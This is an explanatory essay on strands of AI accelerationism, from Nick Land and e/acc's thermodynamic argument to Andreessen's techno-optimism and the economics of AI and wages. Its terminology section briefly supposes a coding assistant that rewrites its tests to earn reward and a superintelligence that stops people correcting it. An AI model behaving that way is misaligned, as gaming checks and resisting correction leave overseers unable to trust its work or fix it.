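# Varieties of AI accelerationism, from e/acc to defensive acceleration

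## What accelerationism means and four questions that divide it

In current debates about artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that technological progress, especially in AI, should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it. Its supporters include venture capitalists, software engineers, economists and a few philosophers, and their reasons often conflict. Many hope for cheap energy and cures for diseases. Others worry less about delay than about a few companies gaining control of AI, and some would be content to see machines replace humanity.

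The term "accelerationism" predates the debate about AI and began as a critic's label for a strand of philosophy about capitalism. Most people who now want faster AI would hardly recognise that philosophy's texts.

### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

In their 1972 book *Anti-Oedipus*, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. Markets were dissolving old customs and institutions, and they suggested that the right response might be to push that process further instead of withdrawing from it. Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in England from 1987 to 1998, took up this suggestion but imagined a much bleaker outcome. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small group at Warwick that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, electronic dance music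 and the occult.

Land's main idea is that markets and technology form a single system that drives itself, which accelerationists call techno-capital. A thermostat is a negative feedback circuit, because it switches the heating off when a room gets too warm and so brings the temperature back to where it was. Land thinks trade and industry form a positive feedback circuit, in which each change produces more change in the same direction. Trade pays for machines, the machines make more goods to trade, the profits buy better machines, and each round goes faster than the last. Land wrote in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) that this loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and he called mankind "its temporary host, not its master". His advice, so far as he gives any, is to go further into the process. Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026) traces the idea to the early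 1990s, when Land gave up on revolt against capitalism and came to see its technology, and the artificial minds it might produce, as a stronger blow to human self-importance than any uprising.

Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist who opposed accelerationism, gave it that name in a 2010 book, borrowing the word from a 1967 science-fiction novel. Land had not used the term for his own ideas. Noys applied it to theorists who wanted to make capitalism more extreme on the principle of "the worse the better", and according to Aeon he explicitly linked it to Land only in a second book, in 2014. By then there was also a left-wing version, set out in a 2013 manifesto by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, which proposed taking over capitalism's technology and using it to get beyond capitalism. Land thought this was hopeless because, in his view, anything that keeps social change accelerating is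 itself capital, so no one can keep the acceleration and discard the rest of capitalism.

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) still defines the movement by its wish to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". Very few people who now ask for faster AI want that, and many want more capitalism. Noys acknowledges this and sees the newer movement as the right-wing strand of accelerationism, surviving in company boardrooms.

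That newer movement is effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack". It began in May 2022, when four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter and one of them, Beff Jezos, announced the idea on Twitter. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and devotes part of its effort to the dangers of AI. E/acc borrows a little from Land. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos, writing as beff, credited Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, then built on it an argument from physics that does not appear in Land's 2017 essay.

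The slogan might have remained an online joke. Jezos admits that his announcement was partly meant as one, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the dangers of AI became front-page news. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement about the risk of extinction. This bewildered some technologists, because the builders of a new technology normally promote it and leave the warnings to outsiders. *Tech Strikes Back* argues that e/acc spread well beyond people who worked on AI because it also answered years of public hostility to the technology industry. That seems a better explanation than the physics,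 which few of the new supporters discussed.

The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among those who added "e/acc" to their online profiles. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Fortune (2023) described as an effective-accelerationist text. Sobchak mentions in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Yet the manifesto contradicts Land on the point that matters most to him. Andreessen wrote that "All the machines work for us," whereas Land described humanity as the machine's host. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied with an essay in favour of speeding up some technologies ahead of others.

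Interest in Land himself revived a little later. The art magazine *Spike* noted with some disbelief that in 2025 several publications, including the *Financial Times*, were running long articles about him, and that the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson was discussing the Warwick group. Violent far-right accelerationism shares only a name with these ideas. Its followers commit terrorist attacks in the hope that society will collapse and a white ethnostate will replace it.

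### Some terms

Most of the AI in dispute consists of large models, which engineers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules they follow. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does its job well. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which lets them watch for abuse or withdraw the product. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights and cannot take them back afterwards. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it and modify it.

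Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research, engineering, strategy and presumably the design of further AI. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the assistant learns to rewrite the tests. It has learned what the company rewarded rather than what the company wanted, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. A programming assistant with this flaw wastes a few hours of someone's time. The worry about superintelligence is that a system with the wrong goals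 might be able to stop people from correcting it. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the AI does what its user asks and the user wants to do harm.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. Many effective altruists consider misaligned superintelligence an existential risk. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observes that they often still push for superintelligence, but on a slower timeline, so their disagreement with e/acc is largely about pace and precautions.

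### The four questions

People who want faster AI, or who do not want it slowed, can disagree with each other on at least four matters:

1. How capable will AI become?
2. How great are its risks?
3. What is speed good for?
4. Would it matter if AI replaced humanity?

The first two questions are about forecasts. The third is about what a person hopes to gain by going faster, which might be higher incomes, better defences against attack, a lead over a rival country or more intelligence in the universe. The fourth is about values, and someone can answer it without a view on whether replacement will happen.

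Two invented people, Joan and Pavel, would both sign a petition for quicker data centre permits, though they expect and want different things from AI. Joan buys equipment for a group of hospitals. She expects AI to become a very useful tool, something like electricity, and she wants it soon because patients are waiting. She thinks its risks are like those of any new medical device. She finds the idea of machines replacing humanity horrible, but she also considers it fiction. Pavel is a physicist at a start-up. He expects superintelligence within his lifetime and thinks of it as a successor species. He gives humans perhaps a one in three chance of keeping control over it, and he does not mind, because he wants progress to bring more intelligence, whoever has it.

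A legislature is now considering a safety bill that would require a company, before releasing a very large model, to show an outside inspector that people can shut the model down and that it does not work around its instructions. A model that failed could not be released until the company fixed it. Joan supports the bill because a hospital has no use for equipment that ignores instructions, and a few months' delay costs her less than a recall would. Pavel opposes it because it is meant to keep humans in charge of something he expects to be wiser than they are. A campaigner who treated them alike because both are called accelerationists would lose one of their votes.

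Changing just one of the other three answers can change a vote, even when the answer to the first question, tool or successor, stays the same. Suppose Pavel keeps his forecast of superintelligence and his one in three, but decides that the end of human control would be a catastrophe. He now has a far stronger reason to support the bill than Joan ever had. Or suppose Joan still expects a mere tool but comes to believe that it could help a small group produce a deadly virus. She will find the bill too weak, since it tests whether a model obeys, and such a group would want an obedient model. Or suppose Joan's answer to the third question changes, and her reason for speed is a race with a hostile state instead of patients on a waiting list. The delay that seemed minor might then lose the lead, and she could well vote no without changing her mind about capability, risk or replacement.

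The four questions are not fully independent. Someone who is certain that AI will never be more than a tool cannot consistently fear a rogue superintelligence, so an answer to the first question can rule out some answers to the second. The word "risk" can also cause confusion because it combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Joan and Pavel could agree on the probability that machines will displace people, and she would still call it a danger while he called it progress. Keeping the second question separate from the fourth requires asking how likely each outcome is before asking who would regret it.

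### The camps

People tend to fall into camps based on how they answer the four questions. Six of these camps matter most in the debate over AI.

| Camp | In one line |
|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Push AI and economic growth ahead without restriction, in line with thermodynamics, evolution and free markets. |
| Market techno-optimism | Technology and free markets reliably serve people, and AI is a tool that people control. |
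| Progress studies and abundance | Find out what makes societies advance, and clear away the institutional obstacles to it. |
| Defensive acceleration (d/acc) | Speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that do harm or concentrate it. |
| Open-weight advocacy | Let anyone download, run and modify capable AI models. |
| Successionism | It would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. |

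These are simplifications, and people mix their answers. Andreessen wore the e/acc label and wrote the founding text of market techno-optimism, so he belongs in two rows. The founders of e/acc are also hard to place. beff wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not be biological, but he applied the label "post-humanist" only to parts of the movement, including himself. The founders don't dismiss all safety work either. Another founder, who writes as Bayeslord, complained about being told that e/acc opposes alignment research, and The New Atlantis quotes him calling such "reliability engineering" valuable work. Party politics is also little help in sorting people, since e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

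Opponents can also agree more than allies do. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists assumptions that rival groups in Silicon Valley share without much noticing, among them that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. It compares the groups to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would look small to a medieval peasant who had just learned about elections. On the first of the four questions, an e/acc founder may agree with the safety researcher he mocks and disagree with someone like Joan, who wants the same data centres built.

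## Effective accelerationism and the argument from physics

Most people who want faster technological progress argue from its benefits. The founders of e/acc also argue from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They believe it shows which way the universe is going and why people should help it go that way.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast Manifold, Guillaume Verdon, the Canadian physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, described how he came to this argument. He studied black holes and information theory before moving to quantum computing, where he wrote some of the earliest algorithms for running AI on quantum machines. He felt watched at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, so he opened an anonymous account where he could think in public. He chose the name to make people suspect someone at Amazon. He and Bayeslord wrote up the movement's principles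 during two weeks of holiday, shortly before he founded Extropic, which designs energy-saving chips for AI. "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" appeared in July 2022. By Verdon's account, Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan later took up the label.

Verdon admits that Beff Jezos is partly a character. He thought social media rewarded extremes, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI and posted up to a hundred times a day. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to what he believes, and the Notes and the interview are better ones.

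### The argument in the Notes

The Notes are a long list of short points, with the argument scattered among them. Put in order, beff reasons like this:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Futures in which matter has done this are exponentially more probable.
2. Life is a case of this process. So is evolution, because many copies of an organism use up energy faster than one. Intelligence is a quicker version of the same thing, since an animal that recognises patterns finds more resources.
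3. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Markets direct resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence.
4. A population adapts faster when its members vary more. Central control suppresses variety, and planners understand society too crudely to make up for the loss.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe", help this process to accelerate, and let free markets find the uses of new technology.

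This argument gives humans no special place, and beff accepts this. The movement has no "particular allegiance" to biological life, and he gives a practical reason. Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and he thinks intelligence can spread to the stars only by moving into non-biological materials. He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also points out that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had been afraid of its offshoots, which resembles the computer scientist Richard Sutton's evolutionary case for AI succession.

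One worry is that our successors might be what philosophers call "zombies", beings that behave as if they were conscious but have no experiences. According to beff, this is not a concern because conscious intelligences would outcompete zombies. He gives no evidence for this beyond a separate guess that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence becomes complex enough. If that guess is right, highly intelligent zombies cannot exist, so there would be none to outcompete. If it is wrong, conscious intelligences would have an advantage only if experience improved their performance, since selection acts only on what a system does. Two machines that mine the same asteroid at the same speed with the same resources are equally fit, even if only one of them feels anything. If feeling required extra circuitry, the zombie would need fewer resources and would outcompete the conscious machine.

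### What England proved

The argument draws on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) calculated the least heat that anything must give off when it copies itself.

England's reasoning starts with how likely a process is to run backwards. A film of two molecules colliding looks just as plausible in reverse, but a film of a burning match does not, because the match releases heat that spreads into the air and won't flow back. The more heat a process releases, the less likely its exact reverse is, with the probability falling exponentially. England applied this to a dividing bacterium, where the reverse would be a newly made bacterium turning back into the food it grew from. Nobody will ever see that happen, but its probability can be estimated.

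Let g be the rate at which each bacterium makes copies, and δ the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. Let Δs be the total entropy produced by one act of copying, in natural units. Then

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ), or equivalently g ≤ δ × e^Δs.

The amount of dissipation and the tendency to fall apart therefore set a maximum rate of growth. The preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) includes an example with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. One self-copying RNA molecule doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years. England calculated that each copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the value measured in experiments is about 10. DNA is much more durable, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16, which is more than it can. A DNA molecule could copy itself this way only much more slowly.

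The inequality limits growth, but it does not imply that the universe favours dissipation. A system can dissipate a great deal of energy without replicating, as a boiling kettle does. If one strain of bacteria gives off ten times as much heat as another and divides at the same speed, both can satisfy the inequality, and nothing in it makes the strain that gives off more heat more likely to take over.

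England's comments on bacteria count against beff's reading. According to MIT News, he found that the gut bacterium *E. coli* produces at most about six times the minimum heat when it divides (the preprint had put it below three times). His calculation treats heat as a loss, and he admired the bacterium for keeping it low enough to come impressively close to perfect efficiency.

The limit itself may apply more narrowly than it seems to. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general framework but rejects its application to living things. The problem lies in δ, the rate of copying in exact reverse. When Kolchinsky extended the inequality to a population of n replicators, the minimum entropy per copy became ln(g/δ) + ln n, which grows without limit as the population grows. But making one more bacterium produces only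 a finite amount of entropy, so the per-head rates of growth and reversal cannot both be fixed.

Real bacteria die by breaking down into waste, not by reversing their replication, and no general law connects the rate at which they die to the heat released when they replicate. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Using that figure as δ in England's formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, whereas England estimated the actual amount at 330 billion. The minimum is too low, by a factor of tens of billions, to be of any use to a biologist.

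A defender of the Notes could fairly object that this is the wrong paper. The Notes refer to "dissipative adaptation", an idea that England developed afterwards, and Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, come much closer to what the argument needs. They considered a collection of particles that an outside force keeps pushing, and asked which of two possible arrangements, A or B, was more likely to form. The logarithm of the odds in favour of A is the sum of four differences between A and B:

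- how many microscopic arrangements count as A, compared with B;
- how easily the system can get back to where it started;
- how much heat it gives off on average along the way;
- how much that heat fluctuates, which counts against an arrangement.

If the first two are equal, the system tends to end up in arrangements that formed while reliably giving off a lot of heat. Perunov and colleagues illustrated this with a particle that can hop left or right over two equal barriers. They made the left barrier rise and fall, along with the energy of the place behind it. The particle then hopped left more often, and only its leftward hops released heat. The result is real, and it is surprising because nothing in the model reproduces or undergoes natural selection.

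This result still falls short of the first premise. beff claims an exponential bias towards futures with more dissipation, and cites the theorem of Jarzynski and Crooks. But the exponential in Crooks's result compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with another, which is why the 2014 paper needed the other terms. The paper says that the path with the highest average heat is "not predicted" to be a likely one, because the heat may fluctuate too much, and that much of the heat in such systems comes from cycling through the same states. The heat it counts is also released while an arrangement forms, which does not mean the arrangement will keep dissipating heat afterward. Lava, for example, releases plenty of heat as it sets, but the solid rock does not continue to do so.

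Physicists disagree about the wider idea. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) takes England's work to show that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation. In September 2026, *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* defended a general principle of maximum dissipation and applied it to evolution. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, argue that such principles generally hold only close to equilibrium, and living things are far from it. One of their counterexamples is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. When they raised the fuel concentration in a model of it from 1 to 10 units, dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 units and then fell. Their model of a biological clock also kept time most regularly at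 an intermediate level of dissipation. A universal preference for dissipation is at best one side of an open debate, but beff presents it as settled physics.

### Variety and selection

The premise about variety rests on firmer science. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Fitness, in this setting, is the average number of offspring that an individual leaves. If generations do not overlap, every type breeds true and each type's fitness stays the same, then

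change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness.

To find the variance, take each individual's difference from the mean, square it, and average the squares.

Suppose half a population has fitness 1.0 and half has fitness 1.2. The mean is 1.10, everyone is 0.1 away from it, and the variance is 0.01. The formula gives a rise of 0.01 / 1.10, or about 0.009. Counting offspring gives the same answer. A hundred individuals of each type leave 100 and 120 offspring, so the fitter type makes up 120 of the 220, and the new mean is about 1.109. If the two types had fitness 0.9 and 1.3 instead, the mean would still start at 1.10 but rise by 0.036, four times as much. With no variation, it would not rise. Up to this point, beff is right that variety speeds adaptation.

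But the theorem is about reproductive success and does not measure anyone's welfare. The Notes apply it to "any collection of organisms", including companies, so suppose the two types are lenders. Half offer plain loans and open just enough branches to replace the ones that close, which gives them a fitness of 1.0. The other half trap their customers in late fees, spend the money on new branches and reach 1.2. As before, mean fitness rises by 0.009, but the borrowers get poorer. To call this progress, beff has to assume that the companies that do best in a market are the ones most useful to civilisation. Fisher's theorem does not establish this, though it is often true.

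Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. In the example, the fitter type eventually takes over and adaptation stops. The business equivalent is a monopoly, and a competition authority that broke it up would be using central control to increase variety.

Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, proposed a sensible compromise to Verdon, which was to keep as much variety as possible and remove only the small chance of something going terribly wrong for humans. Verdon said this was impossible because unexpected breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters. Fisher's formula suggests otherwise, at least when the disaster is recognisable in advance. Adding an equally large third type with fitness zero to the original population raises the variance so much that mean fitness increases by 0.376 in one generation instead of 0.009. But the new mean is 1.109 with or without the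 third type, so adaptation looks forty times faster only because a third of the population left no offspring.

Verdon's best response is that nobody can tell beforehand which experiment will fail. That is a strong reason to let restaurants open without asking an official which menus will sell, since a bad restaurant ruins only its owner. It is a much weaker reason to allow an experiment whose failure could affect everyone, because selection works only if there are survivors.

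The Notes give other reasons to distrust central control. Officials rely on simple models of a chaotic society, information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. These are good arguments, and economists made similar ones against central planning long before e/acc existed. They do not depend on thermodynamics. They count for less against a narrow rule, such as a requirement that people can switch a model off, because an inspector can check compliance without predicting the economy.

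### From what happens to what should happen

Even if all the science were sound, it would only describe what tends to happen, whereas the Notes end by telling people what to do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts about how things are cannot show how they ought to be without an added premise about what is worth wanting. The phrase "will of the universe" hides that missing premise by treating a physical tendency as a wish.

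A reader of beff's Notes made this objection with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. Everything he says about nitrogen may be true, but that is no reason to let her die.

The usual reply is that resisting selection is futile. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, describes the e/acc manifesto, in which the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Verdon's version is "accelerate or die". Hsu said on Manifold that if half the world slows AI down and the other half does not, the second half will dominate and the first will become irrelevant. Verdon agreed and added that nobody has the power to stop progress.

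If that were true, it would make acceleration unavoidable, but not necessarily good. Death is unavoidable too, and few people take that as a reason to die sooner. Verdon also doesn't seem to believe consistently that acceleration is unavoidable. In the same interview, he feared that his opponents might set up a world government and stifle progress, and he took credit for helping to keep the United States from over-regulating AI. If campaigns can change the outcome, people have to decide which outcome they want, and the physics doesn't help them do that.

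"Accelerate or die" makes more sense as practical advice to anyone who wants to last, but then it depends on what is supposed to last. Verdon expects some humans to change their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to become entirely independent, and he says he is at peace with all of these outcomes. Someone who wants her grandchildren to survive has no reason to hurry towards independent machines, however well those machines do.

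People also resist selection all the time, and often succeed. Insulin, for example, keeps alive children with diabetes who would otherwise die. Verdon himself does not want to leave everything to selection. When he talked to Manifold about settling Mars, he considered letting huge numbers of people be born there so that the few who happened to suit the planet would survive. He preferred to engineer the settlers' genes in advance, because otherwise most would suffer and die.

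Hsu's point that the world is divided is the strongest part of the reply. A country that slows down alone may well lose ground to one that does not, and Verdon doubts that China would keep to an agreement to pause. Whether he is right depends on what rival governments can monitor and what they stand to gain, not on England's work on bacteria.

### The 2026 version

Verdon later supplied the premise missing from the Notes when he said on Manifold that e/acc is a framework for deriving what is good from physics. He said the right measure of progress is how much free energy a civilisation captures and uses to sustain itself and grow. The Kardashev scale quantifies this by ranking civilisations by their energy use. Verdon accepted Hsu's suggested test, in which aliens arrive and are impressed that the inhabitants capture half the energy of their sun.

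Counting only the energy that a system uses to maintain itself avoids one problem with the Notes. If turning free energy into entropy were good in itself, the Sun would be far more admirable than humanity, since it does so on a vastly larger scale.

However, Verdon also told Manifold that he wants civilisation to last as long as possible, and that intelligence is "the ultimate good". These aims can conflict. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years on modest amounts of energy and with virtually no intelligence, while a civilisation could capture half its star's output and destroy itself within a century. Extropic aims at ten thousand times more intelligence per watt, which is an odd goal for someone who values energy use rather than intelligence. Verdon's answer is to multiply a civilisation's total energy by the intelligence it gets per watt. That may be a reasonable goal, but it is his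 choice and doesn't follow from the laws of thermodynamics.

Verdon prefers his measure to pleasure and pain, which he says effective altruists count. He argues that a society that maximised pleasure would end up with slot machines, endless short videos and drugs. Many philosophers share that worry. He goes further and says that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics, and that pain is only a noisy signal that a creature may not survive or pass on its genes. If a man in agony has a day to live, morphine will not prolong his life, and the warning that pain provides is no longer useful to him. Almost anyone would still give him morphine, and Verdon's remarks about Mars suggest that he would too.

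He sounds less fatalistic about AI than his slogan suggests. He told Manifold that he wants humans and machines to live in symbiosis, and he believes that people who dwell on disaster make it more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for ideas that make themselves true. He worries most about a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or state dominate everyone else, so he wants capable AI spread as widely as possible. This position is close to that of Buterin, whom he has debated.

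He used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks it must be balanced with some central control. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a large system, only a few simple instructions should come back down, just as the US Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that AI might one day need some regulation of this kind, but he wants none until people understand how the technology works.

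## Market techno-optimism

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues for free markets from economics, whereas Verdon argues for them from thermodynamics. The manifesto is a long series of short declarations, most of which begin "We believe".

Andreessen's argument starts with economic growth, which can come from a larger population, greater use of natural resources, or technology that produces more from the same inputs. People in rich countries are having fewer children and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. He thinks nearly everything else people want, including welfare programmes, depends on growth, and that people in a society without it end up fighting over what they already have.

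Andreessen trusts markets to direct all this because of a problem the economist Friedrich Hayek described. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and most of it never reaches a planner, but prices pass it on. When frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises, and people in Oslo drink a little less coffee without hearing about the frost. Prices work well for costs that fall on the buyer or the seller. He writes that an exchange happens only if both sides benefit, which is roughly true but leaves out everyone else. If smoke from the coffee roaster gives the neighbours asthma, the price of coffee won't reflect it.

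Andreessen argues that the benefits of innovation go mostly to the public, and he calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society, largely through lower prices. By that estimate, the inventor of a pump worth $100 million to the world would make about $2 million before rivals copied the design, and farmers would get the remaining $98 million.

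Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. It does not show that every innovation benefits the public, or that everyone gets a share of the 98%. The pump could save farmers a lot of money and still ruin the people who made the older pumps. The figure also depends on competition, since a company whose rivals could never catch up would keep far more than 2%.

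Even so, this is one of the better arguments for acceleration, and Andreessen could have taken it further. If the pump had cost $3 million to develop, its inventor would have given up, although farmers stood to gain $98 million. Private companies will therefore neglect a lot of worthwhile research. But a company may also bear only a small part of the damage when its product goes wrong, and then it will take risks that are bad for everyone else.

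### Land's machine, working for people

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, counts Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among his patron saints, and says he believes in accelerationism. Yet he thinks the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and unlike the founders of e/acc, he wants far more human life. He thinks the Earth could easily hold 50 billion people, about six times as many as now, with more on other planets.

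Andreessen's reason for wanting more people comes from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because they have ideas. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that intelligence will become "too cheap to meter". If a machine can produce a good idea for a fraction of a cent, another billion people will add little to the supply of ideas, and he would have to want them for their own sake.

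On replacement, Andreessen is closer to Joan, the hospital buyer, than to Pavel, although he expects much more from AI than she does. He writes that people will always be the masters of technology, and elsewhere he has called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error".

Towards the end, the manifesto lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. Some are predictable for an admirer of Hayek, such as central planning, bureaucracy and monopoly. He also blames ideas such as "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" for a six-decade campaign of "demoralization". His main example is nuclear power. He thinks the precautionary principle (roughly, that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe) did enormous harm by holding it back, and he believes that slowing AI would cause deaths too. The example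 is serious, but the list goes much too far. It includes risk management, for instance, which venture capitalists themselves use when they spread their money over many start-ups because most fail.

### An investor's argument

Andreessen makes money from AI companies. He is a general partner of the venture capital firm he co-founded, whose website lists AI among its main areas of investment, and general partners usually take a share of a fund's profits. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Lighter rules on AI would probably raise the value of what Andreessen owns. If Nordhaus is right, investors and founders will get only a small share of what AI is worth, but the total would be so large that their share would still be worth having.

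In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis asked Andreessen what return he expected from promoting these ideas. Andreessen talked about the founders he backs, who find it hard enough to build something new without critics calling them evil.

Andreessen's financial interest in AI is a reason to be careful about what he might have left out, but it does not make him wrong. He may have invested in AI because he already believed the argument, and anyone can check a theorem in economics without trusting the person who cites it. He has likewise accused some supporters of AI regulation of self-interest, calling them "bootleggers" who stand to profit from it, but their motives don't settle whether the regulation is a good idea either.

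### Comparative advantage and wages

If artificial intelligence becomes too cheap to meter, it is not obvious why anyone would pay for human intelligence. Andreessen answers that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology" in a properly free market. The British economist David Ricardo developed the idea in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

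Hendrickson (2026) defends the same view in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* with an example about two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. Suppose they agree to trade 3 carrots for a banana. Adam grows only carrots and ends up with 5 carrots and a banana, one carrot more than he could have managed alone. Betty grows only bananas and ends up with 4 bananas and 3 carrots, also one carrot more than she could have managed alone. So Adam has useful work even though Betty is better at growing both crops, and people might likewise have useful work alongside an AI that outdid them at everything.

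If machines can do exactly what Adam does, and there can be any number of them, competition among them to trade with Betty pushes the price of a banana up to 4 carrots, because they gain from trading at any lower price. Adam is back to 4 carrots and a banana, as if he had never met Betty, though he works as hard as before. Ricardo's reasoning shows that trade leaves Adam no worse off than he would be alone, but not that he will be as well off as he was before the machines arrived.

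The same thing can happen to a wage. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and then an AI arrives that does an hour of her work for $0.50. Its owner can run as many copies as clients want at that cost. Clients may still hire the bookkeeper, but only if she charges about $0.50. If she can also prune fruit trees, and a robot would cost $12 for an hour of that, she should become a gardener and charge up to $12. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, proves a general version of this for an economy with AGI and plenty of computing power:

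highest possible wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to replicate the worker.

The second term refers to whichever of her tasks takes the most computing power to replicate.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so a promise of employment means little unless it also covers pay. A bookkeeper earning $0.50 an hour would have to work 2,000 hours to pay a monthly rent of $1,000, and a month has only about 730 hours. High employment would be unlikely to last at that wage anyway, because most people wouldn't work for so little.

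Andreessen has a separate argument about pay. Markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, he says, and technology raises productivity, so technology raises wages. But marginal productivity is the extra output from one more worker, and it can fall while the economy as a whole becomes far more productive. Barnett illustrates this with a standard formula:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In the production function Y = A × L^a × K^b, Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and AI workers multiply the labour supply by ten while nothing else changes. Output nearly quadruples, but the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its original level, and better technology would then raise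 it further. The effect on wages therefore depends on whether capital and technology can keep up with the number of AI workers.

Wages have so far kept up with new machines, and Andreessen is right that history supports him. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) found that the decline in the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers, accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that more automation would still raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. In their model, though, wages peak at a certain labour share, and automation that pushes the share below that point makes workers poorer.

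His best reply is that when a product gets cheaper, everyone who buys it has in effect received a raise. If AI made everything sixty times cheaper, the bookkeeper's $0.50 would buy what $30 buys now. But she is in trouble if AI does her job cheaply while her food and rent stay expensive.

### When computing power is scarce

The bookkeeper's wage fell so far because anyone could run another copy of the AI. But if chips are scarce, using AI for one job means doing without it in another. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2026) imagines an AI doctor whose one-hour appointment is worth $1,000, compared with $200 for a human doctor's. The AI appointment takes one unit of computing power, which could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it on the patient would waste $1,000, so the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI appointment is worth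 five times as much.

Smith's doctor is safe only while computing power stays expensive. Suppose five of her appointments are as good as one of the AI's. She can charge at most a fifth of what the AI costs. When a unit of computing power costs $2,000, her limit is $400, which doesn't affect her because her appointment is worth only $200. If chipmakers build enough chips to bring the price down to $500, her limit falls to $100. If the price falls to $2.50, she earns $0.50, like the bookkeeper.

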